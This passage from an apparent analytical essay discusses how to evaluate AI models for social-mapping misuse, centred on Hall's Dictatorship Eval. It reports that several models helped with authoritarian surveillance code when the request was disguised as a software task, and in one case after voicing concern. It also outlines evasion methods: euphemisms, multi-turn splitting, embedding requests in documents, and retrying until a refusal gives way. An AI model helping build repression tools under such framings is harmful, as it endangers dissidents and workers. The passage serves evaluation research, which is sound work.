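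Publishing a score takes little effort, and a series of scores would show whether models were improving faster at inferring trust than at inferring rank. But a score deserves attention only if it predicts performance on other tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that when a safe task stands in for a dangerous one, performance on it should explain at least a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks not used to fit the prediction. A score for social inference should also predict better than a general benchmark does. It adds nothing if a reading comprehension test forecasts success at simulated fraud equally well.

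Developers might also publish the score and never act on it. They could reduce this risk by deciding in advance how to respond to a large increase, such as by running a trial with human participants or more closely monitoring accounts that process many people's data. The present evidence justifies using the score to prompt further investigation, but not much more.

### Testing whether models comply

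The remaining option is to test whether a model helps when someone asks it to map people for a harmful purpose. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tests whether models help with authoritarian requests in general. Its 138 scenarios are based on the methods of past authoritarian governments and include requests to build a mass surveillance system, spread disinformation, or use customers' data to find and target a company's critics. Some scenarios involve governments and others involve AI companies.

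Hall tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 in March 2026, with requests at six levels of difficulty. The easiest was a plain request. Harder ones used euphemisms, spread the request over several turns or placed it in a document. At the hardest level, the model had to make an innocent-looking change to software whose code clearly showed an authoritarian purpose. Other language models graded each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more meant the tested model had refused or resisted the harmful part.

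Claude and GPT-5.4 resisted all the plain requests, and Gemini resisted most of them. Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. When the request came over several turns, Claude and GPT-5.4 still resisted every time, while DeepSeek complied every time. But at the hardest level, all five models did nearly everything they were asked. GPT-5.4, for instance, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning the database's purpose. In a rare exception, Claude declined to improve code for identifying political dissidents and disrupting their activities.

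This pattern also appeared in some real surveillance operations, where Claude refused to profile people but helped write the software for doing it. A compliance test therefore suits the documented misuse better than a skill test. It also partly avoids the problem of legitimate use, because each scenario includes the purpose as well as the task.

Hall attributes the failures in code to models' inability to evaluate the systems they work on, but models may also recognize a problem and help anyway. In at least one case, Claude raised a significant concern about the code and still made the change. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by asking the model, in a fresh conversation, what the software is for. A model that answers correctly but still helps needs different training from one that doesn't recognize the problem.

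People also disagree about whether refusal is the right goal. In Hall's account, one side argues that models are doing more and more of people's work and will become tools of repression unless developers train them to resist. The other side argues that a model often cannot tell repression from normal administration, and that private companies should not decide which requests an elected government may make. Hall thinks both sides are partly right, and wants models to recognise what they are building but laws, contracts and democratic institutions to determine what they should do about it.

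The second worry is especially serious for social mapping. A request to "find the informal leaders in this department" could come from a manager planning a reorganisation or one planning to dismiss union organisers. A model that refused both would be irritating and not much safer, since the second manager could leave out the reason. A fair test would pair requests that share a task but differ in the evidence about its purpose, and it should penalise a model for refusing the harmless one.

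Hall's results also have limits. Humans had not yet checked a sample of the automatic grades. The test used the public models, so it does not measure what a government or a company's own staff could do with special access. Refusals also give less protection than they seem to if the user can keep trying. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of getting help at least once.

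Compliance rates also don't measure how well a model does the task. Suppose one model can find 80% of the unstated ties in an archive, and refuses 95% of plain requests to map dissidents but only 5% of requests presented as a software task. Another finds 40% and never refuses. On plain requests, a user would get an average of 4% of the ties from the stronger model and 40% from the weaker one. On software tasks, the stronger model would supply 76% and the weaker one still 40%. A developer that tested only skill would wrongly conclude that the stronger model was the greater risk on plain requests, while one that tested only plain requests would miss that it was the greater risk on software tasks. To find out which model is more useful for repression, a developer would have to measure skill and compliance together, on the kinds of requests that real users make.
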